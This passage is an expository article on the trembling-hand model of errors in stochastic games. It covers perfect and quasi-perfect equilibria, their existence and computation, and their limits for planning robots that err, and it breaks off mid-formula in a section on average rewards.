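# The trembling-hand model of errors in stochastic games and its limits

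## Stochastic games and the errors players make in them

The trembling-hand model is a standard way to describe players' mistakes in game theory. A player intends one action but, with some small probability, takes a different one, just as someone reaching for a lift button may press the one next to it. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced the model in 1975 to rule out solutions of a game that hold only if no player ever makes a mistake. Computer scientists have since used it to plan for robots and other machines that sometimes depart from their plans. The mistakes often occur in a stochastic game, in which chance and the players' actions together determine each new situation.

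### States, actions and turns

Lloyd Shapley defined stochastic games in 1953. In *Stochastic games*, Solan and Vieille (2015) describe his model as the first general dynamic model of a game. The basic two-player form has a finite set of *states*, and each player has a finite set of *actions* in each state.

In each stage of a stochastic game, as Renault (2019) describes it in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, both players see the current state, and each picks an action without seeing the other's. The state and the two actions determine a *reward* for each player and the *transition probabilities*. The transition probability p(t | s, i, j) is the probability that the next stage takes place in state t if the players choose actions i and j in state s. Both players then learn what the other did, the next state is drawn at random from these probabilities, and the process repeats. Renault's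 games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In a general-sum game, both players can do well or badly together. A state that play can never leave is *absorbing*. A wrecked robot, for example, is usually in an absorbing state.

In many games in computer science, players take turns instead of moving simultaneously. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) divides the states between Player 1 and Player 2, and only the owner of a state chooses an action there. Turn-taking is a special case of simultaneous play in which one of the players has only one available action in each state (Thuijsman, *A Survey on Optimality and Equilibria in Stochastic Games*). Turn-based zero-sum games are simpler because each player has an optimal strategy that doesn't randomise, whereas simultaneous moves can force a player to randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors.

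A stochastic game with only one player is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. The player acts, and the next state depends on that action and on chance. A robot crossing an empty warehouse faces an MDP, but it faces a game if someone with their own interests is driving a forklift there.

### Strategies, rewards and goals

A *strategy* specifies the player's next action, or the probability of choosing each available action, for every history of past states and actions. A *stationary strategy* depends only on the current state, not on the history or the stage number. *Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Thuijsman, Tijs and Vrieze, 1991) concentrates on stationary strategies partly for convenience, because once both players fix one, play becomes a Markov process and the rewards are fairly simple to compute.

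To compare strategies, a player needs some way of adding up rewards over an unlimited number of stages. The *discounted reward* makes later stages count for less. If R_n is the reward at stage n, and β is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, the discounted reward is the expected value of

$$(1-\beta)\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\beta^{\,n-1}R_n .$$

The factor 1 − β scales the total so that a reward of 1 at every stage gives a total of 1. One can read β as patience. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) offers another reading, in which 1 − β is the probability that the game stops after any given stage. The *limiting average reward* is the average reward per stage, (R_1 + … + R_T)/T, as T grows without limit. Strictly, it is the expected value of the lower limit, because the average may not converge. The rewards from any finite number of opening stages do not affect this average.

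Whether rewards are discounted or evaluated by their limiting average affects which strategies can be optimal. In an MDP with discounted rewards, as Renault shows, some stationary strategy without randomising is optimal, so a planner need only compare a finite number of tables that list one action per state. In discounted zero-sum games, both players still have optimal stationary strategies, but they may have to randomise. With limiting average rewards, a player may have no optimal stationary strategy, as in the classic example, a game called the Big Match.

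In the Big Match, player 1 chooses at each stage whether to wait or stop, while player 2 simultaneously chooses left or right. Waiting earns player 1 nothing against left and 1 against right, and play continues. Stopping fixes player 1's reward for ever, at 1 against left and at 0 against right. With discounting, player 1 can guarantee an expected reward of 1/2 by stopping at each stage with probability (1 − β)/(2 − β). If only the long-run average counts, however, no stationary strategy guarantees player 1 more than 0. If player 1 stops with a fixed positive probability at each stage, player 2 can play right for ever, and player 1 eventually stops and earns 0 from then on. If player 1 never stops, player 2 can play left for ever, and player 1 again gets 0. David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson showed in 1968 that player 1 can guarantee almost 1/2 by adjusting the probability of stopping in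 response to player 2's past choices. Trembles can cause the same problem as stationary stopping, because an error with a small fixed probability at every stage is eventually certain to happen if play continues for ever.

A *Nash equilibrium* of a two-player game is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Thuijsman credits A. M. Fink with proving in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game has an equilibrium in stationary strategies. Under limiting average rewards, an equilibrium may not exist. The Big Match has none, though it does have pairs of strategies from which neither player can gain more than a very small amount by deviating.

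Engineers often care more about whether a particular event happens than about how much reward accumulates. Grover and colleagues work with two such goals. *Safety* means never entering a bad state, and *reachability* means eventually entering a good one. A strategy must achieve its goal with a probability above a chosen threshold. It can meet one goal without meeting the other, as when a delivery robot stays safe by never leaving its charging station and so never reaches its destination.

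The standard theory of rewards covers both goals. If the good state is absorbing and gives a reward of 1 per stage, while every other state gives 0, the limiting average reward equals the probability of reaching the good state.

### Four things that people call errors

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a warehouse, moving one square at a time on a grid. Its strategy calls for "forward" on its current square, but it ends up on the wrong square. What went wrong?

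Perhaps a fault in the controller turned "forward" into "left", and the robot drove left. This is an *execution error*, in which the player intends one action and carries out another.

Perhaps the robot did drive forward but slid sideways on a wet floor. This is noise in the environment's response, which the game's transition probabilities already describe. It affects even a player who never makes mistakes.

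The robot may also have driven left because its planner mixed up two similar junctions and selected left. The wheels carried out that choice correctly, but the choice was mistaken. *Extensive Games of Imperfect Recall and Mind Perfection* (Ayres, 1998) builds a theory around such confusions and uses the term "trembling mind". In its model, a player sometimes mistakes one decision point for another that offers the same actions, and chooses an action that would be sensible there. Someone who knows which decision points look alike can therefore guess which mistakes to expect.

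Finally, the player may have a wrong model of the game. The robot's map might show solid floor where there is now an open loading bay, or put the risk of skidding at one in a thousand when it is one in twenty. The robot can then fail even if the planner reasons correctly from the map and the wheels move as commanded, because the strategy doesn't suit the actual warehouse.

The trembling hand describes a faulty controller. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*, explicitly place the uncertainty in which action the agent instructs, and the environment then executes that instruction faithfully. Selten's version is more psychological. In *Strategic Equilibrium*, van Damme (2002) explains that at each decision the player has a small probability of "momentary insanity", during which some unspecified mechanism picks the action and every available action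 has a chance of being picked. The lapse occurs between intention and act, so players still aim for the best action at every move, taking into account that they and others may slip later. Selten also assumes that lapses are independent, so one slip does not change the probability of another.

Execution errors and noise can be hard to tell apart. Yu and colleagues illustrate their model with a robot that builds an arch out of blocks and sometimes moves the wrong block or puts one in the wrong place. They suggest drifting as a possible cause, and an engineer might well classify a drifting arm as noise. For a single player, an execution error can often be modelled as noise. If "forward" comes out as "left" one time in a hundred, a modeller can say that choosing "forward" leads, one time in a hundred, to wherever "left" would have led. But in the model of Yu and colleagues, an execution error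 can only take the robot somewhere that another available action could have taken it, while noise such as a skid can take it anywhere.

A wrong map differs from a tremble because its effects repeat. A robot that doesn't know about the loading bay will head for the edge on every trip, whereas a tremble is a new random draw each time. Adding random slips to the plan might steer the robot away from the bay by luck, but it won't correct the map.

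### Two routes across a warehouse

A small MDP shows why the details of trembling matter. A robot has to get from the storeroom to the packing station, and at the start it picks one of two routes. On most squares of both routes, a wrong move does negligible harm. The exceptions are called *exposed steps*.

The short route has one step along the unguarded edge of a loading bay. If the robot makes a wrong move there, it falls off and does not return.

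The long route has four exposed steps, each beside a slope that ends in a drop. A wrong move at one of these steps puts the robot on the slope, where it must make a recovery step. If it makes that step correctly, it rejoins the route just past the place where it slipped. If it errs again, it goes over the drop. The robot therefore meets each exposed step only once, and it takes two errors in a row to destroy it.

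There is no second player, the floor is dry, the map is accurate and the planner doesn't confuse one square with another, so only execution errors can cause a failure. Longer routes carry no penalty. Every trip ends either at the packing station or at the bottom of a drop, so safety and reachability are equivalent here, and the probability of arriving is the probability of never falling.

If the robot never errs, both routes always succeed. If it can err, the short route gives it fewer chances to make a dangerous mistake, but on the long route it can make one mistake anywhere and still succeed. Which route is safer depends on how likely errors are at each step and whether one error makes the next more likely.

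Grover and colleagues open with a similar example, in which a drone can take two paths to a target. The direct path passes close to some trees, where a gust could cause a crash. The other path stays farther from the trees, so the drone can withstand a gust. They count how many such disturbances a strategy can withstand, without assigning the gusts any probability.

### Testing an equilibrium and predicting failures

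A *tremble* is an execution error modeled as a random event with a small probability. There are two different reasons to model errors this way.

Game theorists mostly use trembles to choose among equilibria. A stochastic game can have several stationary equilibria, and Li, Dang and Herings, in *Computing perfect stationary equilibria in stochastic games*, point out that some of them may be unstable or counterintuitive. Thuijsman and colleagues describe the idea as asking whether your strategy is still a best reply if your opponent might make small mistakes. The theorist gives every action at least a small probability, finds the equilibria of this perturbed game, and then lets the error probabilities shrink to zero. This doesn't require believing that players really err at any particular rate. Van Damme presents Selten's approach as treating complete rationality as a limiting case of incomplete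 rationality, and no mistakes remain in the limit. In the warehouse, trembles of this kind could break the tie between the two routes, but the owner could not use them to predict how many robots would be lost.

To calculate a strategy's chance of success when a robot makes errors, a planner needs fixed error probabilities. The simplest model uses a single *error rate*, ε, the probability that the robot carries out a given decision wrongly. A fuller model uses an *error distribution*, which lists, for each state and intended action, the probability of every action the robot might take. Yu and colleagues give an example with three available actions, in which the agent instructs the intended one with probability 0.9 and the other two with probabilities 0.04 and 0.06. They then look for the strategy most likely to achieve the goal despite these errors.

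Used this way, a tremble is a claim about a particular machine, and it can be false. If the error distribution understates the danger at the loading bay, the planner may choose the wrong route for the robot, however carefully it optimises. One reason Grover and colleagues give for avoiding error probabilities altogether is that an accurate random model of the errors may be hard to define.

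## Perturbed games and perfect equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium can depend on what a player would do in a situation that never arises. Suppose an entrant is deciding whether to open a shop in a town with only one, owned by an incumbent. If the entrant stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, the incumbent can accept the competition, and both earn 1, or start a price war, and both lose 1. In one equilibrium, the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans a price war. The entrant would lose 1 by entering, and the incumbent can't gain by changing a plan it never has to carry out. But if the entrant did open a shop, the incumbent would do better to accept the competition and earn 1 than to start a price war and lose 1.

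In 1965 Selten proposed ruling out such threats by requiring the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every *subgame*, meaning every part of the game that is a complete game by itself. The incumbent's decision after entry is a subgame, and a price war is a bad choice there, so the equilibrium fails this requirement.

Van Damme (1991) uses a similar example in *Refinements of Nash equilibrium* to show that this requirement can fail after a small change to the game. Suppose the entrant can open on the north or south side of town, with the same payoffs, and the incumbent has to respond without knowing which. The incumbent's decision no longer starts from a single known position, so it doesn't begin a subgame, and the requirement no longer rules out the threat. Selten returned to the problem in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975).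 He conceded that his earlier use of the word "perfect" had been premature, renamed the 1965 idea *subgame perfect*, and kept "perfect" for a stricter idea based on mistakes.

### Giving every action a chance

Selten's solution was to assume that players sometimes make mistakes, so that play can reach every decision. The entrant will then occasionally open a shop by accident, so the incumbent needs a sensible plan for responding.

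To write Selten's lapses in symbols, as van Damme does, let λ_h be the small probability of a lapse at decision point h, and σ_h(c) the positive probability that a lapse there produces action c. A player who intends to choose c with probability s_h(c) therefore actually chooses it with probability

$$(1-\lambda_h)\,s_h(c)+\lambda_h\,\sigma_h(c).$$

A player is equally likely to lapse whatever action they intend. The probability of a lapse is larger than the error rate, because a player who lapses may still take the intended action by chance. For example, if a player has two actions, lapses 2% of the time, and is equally likely to take either action during a lapse, they take the intended action 99% of the time.

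Whatever the player intends, action c has a probability of at least λ_h σ_h(c). Marchesi and Gatti (2021), in *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, define the model directly through these minimums. Each action a has a minimum probability η(a) above zero, and the minimums at any one decision add up to less than 1. A *perturbed game* is the original game with these minimums imposed. In an equilibrium of a perturbed game, players do as well as they can within the minimums, so any action that isn't a best reply gets exactly its minimum probability.

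Now suppose the entrant means to stay out but enters by accident one time in a thousand. Planning a price war leaves the incumbent 2 worse off than planning to accept whenever the entrant enters, and makes no difference when the entrant stays out. The incumbent therefore plans to accept, so the entrant wants to enter. The same argument applies to the version with two sides of town.

A list s of strategies, one for each player, is a *perfect equilibrium* of the original game if there is a sequence of perturbed games whose minimum probabilities all shrink to zero, and each has an equilibrium such that these equilibria converge to s. Van Damme gives an equivalent test that is often easier to apply. There must be a sequence of strategy lists that converges to s, in which every list gives every action a positive probability, and the choices in s must be best replies to every list in the sequence,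 not only to s itself.

A perfect equilibrium needs only one suitable sequence of perturbed games, so it need not remain optimal under every pattern of small mistakes. In the warehouse, if errors are equally likely at every step, the long route remains better as they become very rare, because only two errors in a row can destroy the robot there. If errors at the loading bay vanish much faster than errors elsewhere, the short route remains better, so both routes meet Selten's definition. Other game theorists have ruled out some perfect equilibria by restricting the pattern of mistakes. Roger Myerson did this in 1978 with *proper equilibrium*, in which worse mistakes are much less likely.

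### A two-by-two example

The effect of trembles is easiest to see in a game where two players each move once, simultaneously. Player 1 chooses the row, player 2 chooses the column, and each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(Top, Left) and (Bottom, Right) are both equilibria. At (Bottom, Right), neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, because player 1 gets 0 from either row if player 2 is certain to play Right, and player 2 gets 0 from either column if player 1 is certain to play Bottom.

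Suppose instead that player 2 intends Right but plays Left with probability ε. Top now earns player 1

$$\varepsilon\cdot 1+(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 0=\varepsilon,$$

while Bottom still earns 0. Top is better if ε is one in ten, and it is better if ε is one in a billion. The same calculation makes player 2 prefer Left if there is any chance of Top. In every perturbed game, then, both players put as much probability as they can on Top and Left. As the minimums shrink, their strategies converge to (Top, Left), which is the only perfect equilibrium.

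Trembles don't always favour the equilibrium with the higher payoffs. In the next game, both players' payoffs are twice as high at (Bottom, Right) as at (Top, Left).

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

If player 2 intends Right but slips with probability ε, player 1 earns 2 − ε from Top and 2 − 2ε from Bottom. Player 1 therefore switches to Top, player 2 switches to Left by the same reasoning, and each earns 1.

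In both games, Bottom is *weakly dominated* by Top, meaning that it never does better and sometimes does worse. Trembles give some probability to the cases in which it does worse. Van Damme reports that when two players each move once, the perfect equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria that use no weakly dominated strategy. With three or more players, avoiding weakly dominated strategies is necessary but not sufficient. A strategy might be undominated only because it does well when two opponents make a particular combination of mistakes together, but Selten assumes that players make mistakes independently.

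*Sequential equilibrium*, another well-known refinement, introduced by David Kreps and Robert Wilson in 1982, allows (Bottom, Right). It also uses vanishing trembles, but only to work out what players should believe when something unexpected happens. The players' choices then have to be best at the limit, where Top and Bottom are tied again.

### Why a perfect equilibrium exists

Every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players, actions and decision points, has at least one perfect equilibrium. The proof has two steps.

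Every perturbed game has an equilibrium. Minimum probabilities shrink the set of strategies open to a player, but that set stays closed and bounded, and any mixture of two permitted strategies is also permitted. The usual proof of Nash's theorem uses these properties, so Kakutani's fixed-point theorem still guarantees that some list of strategies is a best reply to itself.

Second, take a sequence of perturbed games whose minimums shrink to zero, and pick one equilibrium from each. These equilibria may not converge, but they all lie in the same closed and bounded set, so some subsequence does. Its limit is a perfect equilibrium by definition, and it is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game. If some player could gain by deviating at the limit, then far enough along the subsequence nearly the same deviation would also be profitable, which is impossible because the players are in equilibrium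 there.

The argument can fail when players have a continuum of choices. In an example of van Damme's, two players each choose a number between 0 and 1/2, and each does best by choosing half the other's number. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. But choosing 0 always earns 0, while any positive number earns more if the other player's choice is positive. The game's one equilibrium therefore uses dominated strategies. A stochastic game without a last stage isn't finite either, even if it has few states and actions, because it has infinitely many decision points.

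### Mistaken plans and mistaken moves

When players move more than once, "every action happens with some small probability" can mean two things. A player might tremble once, at the start, and adopt the wrong plan for the whole game, like a robot that loads the wrong route file. Or the player might have the right plan but tremble separately at each decision, like a robot whose wheels occasionally turn the wrong way.

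Van Damme's example shows how much this matters. Player 1 first chooses Out, which ends the game with 2 for each player, or In. After In, both players know that the game has continued, and they choose simultaneously with these payoffs (one of them, the 2, is an arbitrary choice from the range he allows):

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |

Up is better than Down for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 should therefore expect Up and play Left, and player 1 should go In and collect 3.

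Suppose instead that player 1 trembles over whole plans, intending Out but adopting "In, then Up" with a small probability p and "In, then Down" with a small probability q. Player 2's choice matters only if player 1 trembles. Left gives player 2 a payoff of 1 in either case, while Right gives 2 after Down and 0 after Up, so Right is better whenever q is greater than p. If player 2 plays Right, player 1 can get at most 1 by going In and prefers to stay Out. Perfection over plans therefore allows (Out, Right), even though it depends on player 2 expecting a blunder.

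This equilibrium disappears if players tremble independently at each decision. Even if player 1 went In by accident, player 1 will almost certainly choose Up at the next decision, so player 2 must play Left.

Selten chose this second version. He treated each of a player's decisions as if it were made by a separate *agent*, who shares the player's payoffs but can't control what the player's other agents do. Each agent does the best it can, knowing that the others sometimes slip. Selten called the resulting game the *agent normal form*.

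### Fearing other people's mistakes but not one's own

With separate trembles, players have to worry about their own future mistakes, so they may hand over a decision they could perfectly well make themselves.

Blume and Meier (2019), in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium*, give a small example. Player 1 either keeps control of a choice or passes it to player 2. Whoever has control picks between an outcome worth 1 to both players and an outcome worth 0 to both. If player 1 errs with probability ε₁ and player 2 with probability ε₂, keeping control is worth 1 − ε₁ and passing it on is worth 1 − ε₂. Passing it on is therefore optimal if player 2 is less likely to err, which is the case in some sequences of vanishing trembles. Yet keeping control and choosing correctly guarantees 1, while passing it on yields 0 if player 2 chooses wrongly. The resulting perfect equilibrium uses a weakly dominated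 strategy, which perfection was partly meant to prevent.

In 1984 van Damme proposed *quasi-perfect equilibrium*, in which a player's choice at each decision must be best assuming that the other players tremble a little and that the player will carry out the rest of their own plan correctly. The rest of the definition is nearly unchanged. A player's own earlier slip still matters because it may have led to a decision that the plan would have avoided. In Blume and Meier's example, keeping control is now worth 1 and passing it on is worth 1 − ε₂, so player 1 keeps it.

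The best-known argument for the change is in Mertens's *Two examples of strategic equilibrium* (1995). Hillas and Kohlberg, in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, describe his game as a vote between two players on which of them should make a decision. If they vote for the same person, that person decides. If each votes for the other, the right decision follows automatically. If each votes for themselves, a coin toss picks the decider, who never learns whether the coin or the votes chose them. The right decision gives both players a payoff of 10, while the wrong one gives 0 to the player who made it and 1 to the other.

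The sensible strategy is to vote for yourself and then decide correctly, since no alternative does better, whatever the other player does. With separate trembles, players 1 and 2 make the wrong decision with probabilities e₁ and e₂ when the decision is theirs.

Suppose player 2 votes for player 2. If player 1 does the same, player 2 decides, and player 1's expected loss is 9e₂. If player 1 votes for player 1, the coin decides, and the expected loss is (10e₁ + 9e₂)/2. Voting for player 2 gives the smaller loss whenever 9e₂ < 10e₁, which is true if player 1 is at least as error-prone as player 2. If player 2 votes for player 1 instead, player 1 gets the right decision automatically by voting for player 2, but has an expected loss of 10e₁ by voting for player 1. So the more error-prone player should vote for the other one in both cases.

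One of the two players must be at least as error-prone as the other, so in every perfect equilibrium of this game at least one player votes for the other. The dominant strategies therefore never form a perfect equilibrium, but they do form a quasi-perfect one. When player 1 ignores e₁, the expected loss from voting for player 1 is at most 4.5e₂, compared with 9e₂ for the alternative. Mertens concluded, in a passage that Blume and Meier quote, that the "quasi" concept seems "far superior to the original unqualified perfection itself".

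How convincing this is depends on what the trembles represent. Hillas and Kohlberg distinguish a reading in which players really make mistakes from one in which they are merely a little unsure what others will do. Mertens is surely right under the second reading, since it makes little sense to be unsure of your own plan in the same way. But if players really make mistakes, letting a colleague who is less likely to make one decide is not obviously a blunder, because voting for yourself and deciding correctly is dominant only if you can be sure of carrying it out.

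Blume and Meier find quasi-perfection strange for a related reason. Suppose a single player can take 1 immediately, or move to a second decision where the right choice yields 1 and the wrong choice yields 0. Quasi-perfection permits moving to the second decision because the player expects to make no mistake there. But if mistakes are possible at all, taking 1 immediately is safer. The warehouse robot has the same problem. As the only player, it has nobody else's mistakes to allow for, so the short and long routes look equally safe to it.

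In their own version, each player treats their future mistakes as possible but infinitely less likely than everyone else's. The probabilities of the player's own mistakes go to zero first, while those of the other players' mistakes stay fixed, and then the others go to zero too. This rules out both the needless detour and the needless handover. But the players then disagree about whose mistakes are least likely, since each thinks their own are.

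The dispute makes no difference for almost all payoffs. Blume and Meier cite several proofs that perfect, quasi-perfect and sequential equilibria are the same if the payoffs in a game tree are "generic", meaning that there are no exact coincidences among them. But exact coincidences are common in engineering problems. When all that matters is whether a robot reaches its goal, every outcome is worth either 0 or 1, so many outcomes have the same payoff.

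### Computing a limit

Someone looking for a perfect equilibrium might set ε to one in a million and solve the perturbed game. There is no guarantee that the answer is close to a perfect equilibrium. Etessami, Hansen and colleagues (2014), in *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium*, worked out how small ε has to be for a guarantee. To get within a distance δ of a perfect equilibrium, it is enough that

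$$\varepsilon\le\delta^{\,2^{g}},$$

where g grows polynomially with the length of the game's description. With δ = 0.1 and g = 20, ε is 1 divided by a number with more than a million digits. A computer can still handle such a number indirectly, because squaring 0.1 twenty times in succession produces it.

An algorithm can instead keep ε in the calculation as a symbol. In the two-by-two game, setting ε to 0 at the start makes Top and Bottom tie. Keeping the symbol gives ε for Top and 0 for Bottom, so the algorithm can record that Top is better for every positive ε. In longer expressions, it compares the lowest powers of ε first, because a term like 3ε is greater than 5ε² once ε is small enough. It lets ε go to zero only at the end.

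Marchesi and Gatti describe several methods built on this idea. Miltersen and Sørensen used it in 2010 to find quasi-perfect equilibria in two-player games, and Farina and Gatti did the same for perfect equilibria in 2017. Two-player zero-sum games are easier because their ordinary equilibrium strategies solve a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Adding trembles turns this into a *trembling linear program*, whose coefficients depend on ε. In 2018 Farina, Gatti and Sandholm gave a general method for finding the limit of its solutions in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

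Games that aren't zero-sum are harder to solve, but finding a perfect equilibrium in them is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Etessami and colleagues note that for two players who each move once, finding an exact perfect equilibrium is complete for PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. Finding a Nash equilibrium is complete for the same class. With three or more players, exact equilibria can involve irrational probabilities, so a computer can only approximate them. Etessami and colleagues prove that, in this case, a fast method for approximating either kind of equilibrium would give a fast method for approximating the other.

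Checking whether a proposed solution is a perfect equilibrium can be harder than the results on finding one would suggest. To confirm a Nash equilibrium, one only has to compute each player's payoff from each alternative action. To confirm a perfect equilibrium, one must also show that some pattern of vanishing mistakes supports it. With two players, a test for dominated strategies is enough to show this. With three or more, the problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

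Marchesi and Gatti avoid much of the difficulty by letting players coordinate. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a trusted mediator draws a combination of actions at random and privately recommends to each player their part in it, much as a traffic light signals one driver to go and another to stop, and no player gains by disobeying. In the version for games with several moves, players receive each recommendation only when they reach the relevant decision, and receive no more after disobeying one.

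An ordinary correlated equilibrium can recommend foolish moves at decisions that players never reach if they follow the recommendations, which is the problem Selten originally identified. Marchesi and Gatti therefore require that following the recommendations be a perfect equilibrium of the game with the mediator. Players can tremble while following a recommendation, but the mediator makes no mistakes. Any perfect equilibrium of the game without a mediator also meets this requirement, so a solution always exists.

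An algorithm can find a perfect correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for any number of players, even when the game involves chance. It uses a trembling linear program with exponentially many variables but only polynomially many constraints, and solves a sequence of ordinary linear programs of that shape without writing out all the variables. The equilibrium it finds is not necessarily a good one, and finding the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even without trembles.

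### Imprecision that adds equilibria

Trembles can also enlarge the set of equilibria. Bouyer, Markey and Stan (2016), in *Stochastic Equilibria under Imprecise Deviations in Terminal-Reward Concurrent Games*, study games in which players move simultaneously and receive a reward only when play reaches a final state. Such games may have no Nash equilibrium because players can keep play going for ever while they try to improve their rewards.

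In Bouyer and colleagues' model, a player who deviates from the agreed strategy can't control the new strategy's probabilities exactly, so a deviation upsets the equilibrium only if it stays profitable when those probabilities are slightly off. Every Nash equilibrium meets this weaker condition, and other strategies may too. Equilibria of this weaker kind always exist, some are stationary, and the paper includes an algorithm that finds one in polynomial space. Selten's trembles eliminate equilibria because they affect what players expect while following the equilibrium, whereas this imprecision affects only players who try to deviate.

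### Vanishing mistakes and real ones

Perfect equilibrium makes sense even if nobody ever errs. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991) use decision theory to characterise it in terms of each player's beliefs and preferences. On that view, player 1 in the two-by-two game can be practically certain that player 2 will play Right and still use the remote possibility of Left to break the tie.

The limit also depends on assuming that unexpected moves are mistakes. An incumbent that sees a new shop concludes that the entrant opened it by mistake, and learns nothing about the entrant or the town. Van Damme compares this with slight uncertainty about the payoffs. Suppose there is a tiny chance that a price war would earn both shops 2, perhaps by drawing customers from the next town, and only the entrant knows whether it would. An entrant that knows a war would be profitable has a reason to enter. An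 incumbent that sees a new shop can then infer that a war will be profitable, and start one. An entrant that knows a war would not be profitable foresees this response and stays out.

As the doubt shrinks to zero, the players' behaviour converges to the equilibrium that trembles eliminated. Van Damme reports a general result by Fudenberg and colleagues from 1988 that slight doubts of this kind can justify every Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, if a player may know things about another's payoffs that the other doesn't know. He concludes that refinements may be inappropriate when the model of the game is incomplete. This seriously restricts their use for a robot with an unreliable map.

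Even where slips are the right explanation, passing Selten's test doesn't make a strategy safe at a realistic error rate. Suppose the warehouse robot comes to a crossing where a forklift driver always prefers to stop. Driving straight across is worth 1 to the robot if the driver stops and −100 if the driver doesn't. Waiting is worth 0.99 either way. If the driver errs with probability ε, crossing is worth 1 − 101ε, which beats waiting only when ε is below about one in ten thousand. The mistakes in Selten's test eventually become rarer than that, so in the perfect equilibrium the robot drives straight across. But if the driver errs once in a hundred times, crossing is worth −0.01 on average, and the robot should wait.

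## Perfect equilibrium in stochastic games and the problem of long horizons

Selten's existence proof covers only finite games, and a stochastic game without a last stage isn't finite. Thuijsman and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only stationary strategies. A stationary strategy has one probability for each action in each state, so adding trembles changes only finitely many numbers.

Selten's idea carries over easily to stochastic games in which players discount the future. When players care instead about their average reward over an unlimited horizon, it works in some games and fails in others, because an error with permanent effects is bound to happen eventually and can determine the whole average.

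### Trembles in every state

A perturbed stochastic game imposes Selten's minimum probabilities on the actions in every state and leaves the rewards and transition probabilities unchanged. The minimums apply every time play returns to a state, so a robot that passes the same junction a thousand times could take the wrong turn on any of those passes.

With discounted rewards, a player can judge an action by adding what it earns now to what it leads to later. The value of action i in state s is

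$$(1-\beta)\,r(s,i)+\beta\sum_{t}p(t\mid s,i)\,v(t),$$

where r(s, i) is the expected reward at this stage, p(t | s, i) is the probability of moving to state t, and v(t) is the discounted reward from state t onwards. The first two are averages over whatever the other player might do in state s. All three depend on the trembles, and v(t) includes the player's own future trembles as well as the other player's. The definition therefore follows Selten's original version and not the quasi-perfect one, and a warehouse robot judged this way does have to worry about its own later slips.

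Thuijsman and colleagues show that two stationary strategies form an equilibrium of the perturbed game exactly when every action played with more than its minimum probability has the highest value in its state. A perfect equilibrium is again a limit of such equilibria as the minimum probabilities shrink to zero.

The existence proof has the same two steps as Selten's, but both steps now rely on *continuity*, meaning that a small change in the players' stationary strategies changes their rewards only slightly. Discounted rewards are always continuous because stages in the distant future hardly count, and a small change in strategy has little effect on earlier stages.

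Continuity guarantees that every perturbed game has a stationary equilibrium. It also guarantees that a limit of these equilibria, as the minimum action probabilities go to zero, is an equilibrium of the original game.

### Three equivalent descriptions

Thuijsman and colleagues prove that the following three statements about a pair of stationary strategies are equivalent:

- The pair is a perfect equilibrium.
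- The pair is a limit of *ε-perfect* pairs, with ε shrinking to zero. In an ε-perfect pair, every action has a positive probability, and any action with a probability above ε is a best one.
- The pair is a limit of strategy pairs that give every action a positive probability, and every action that the original pair uses is a best one against each pair in the sequence.

The proof shows that the first statement implies the second, the second implies the third, and the third implies the first. The first step starts from a sequence of perturbed games and sets ε in each game to the largest minimum probability. For the second step, an action that keeps a positive probability in the limit must eventually have a probability above ε, so it must be a best action. The third step constructs perturbed games in which the minimum probability of each action unused in the limit equals its actual probability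 in the sequence.

The third statement is usually the easiest to check, because one only has to find a suitable pattern of small mistakes, without solving any perturbed games.

It is not enough to study only perturbed games in which every action has the same minimum probability, although Thuijsman and colleagues remark that it is. This mistake does not affect the theorem. In the second statement, ε is only an upper limit on the probabilities of inferior actions, and some of those probabilities can be far lower. The two warehouse routes give a counterexample if they take the same time and the robot is patient. Both routes are perfect equilibria, as the previous section explained, but small equal minimums always favour the long one.

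Li and colleagues use equal minimums in their algorithm for discounted games. Every equilibrium of a game with equal minimums is ε-perfect, so the limit is a perfect equilibrium. But the algorithm can't reach perfect equilibria that depend on unequal trembles.

A stationary equilibrium of a discounted game is subgame perfect, because each player's strategy must be a best response from every state. Trembles can still rule out some of these equilibria. Li and colleagues give an example with two states, each equally likely to come next whatever the players do. In one state, nothing happens. In the other, the players face the second two-by-two game from the previous section, with an extra action for each player that gives both players 0. All three pairs of matching actions are stationary equilibria, but only the one that gives each player 1 survives trembles. The one that gives each player 2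 uses weakly dominated actions, as it did when the players moved only once.

Such cases depend on exact coincidences among payoffs. In *A Theory of Regular Markov Perfect Equilibria in Dynamic Stochastic Games*, Doraszelski and Escobar (2009) prove that almost all dynamic stochastic games have finitely many equilibria in strategies of this kind, and that slight changes to the game shift these equilibria only slightly.

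### Average rewards and repairable mistakes

The formula for the value of an action doesn't work for average rewards, because what happens at one stage has no effect on an infinite average. Thuijsman and colleagues replace v(t) with a *relative value* w(t), which measures the advantage a player gets from being in state t. The player then compares actions by r(s, i) plus the expected relative value of the next state.

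Suppose a robot earns 1 at each stage while it is working. At each stage it has a probability ε of breaking down, and then it earns nothing until someone repairs it, which happens with probability q at each later stage. In the long run, the robot spends a fraction

$$\frac{q}{q+\varepsilon}$$

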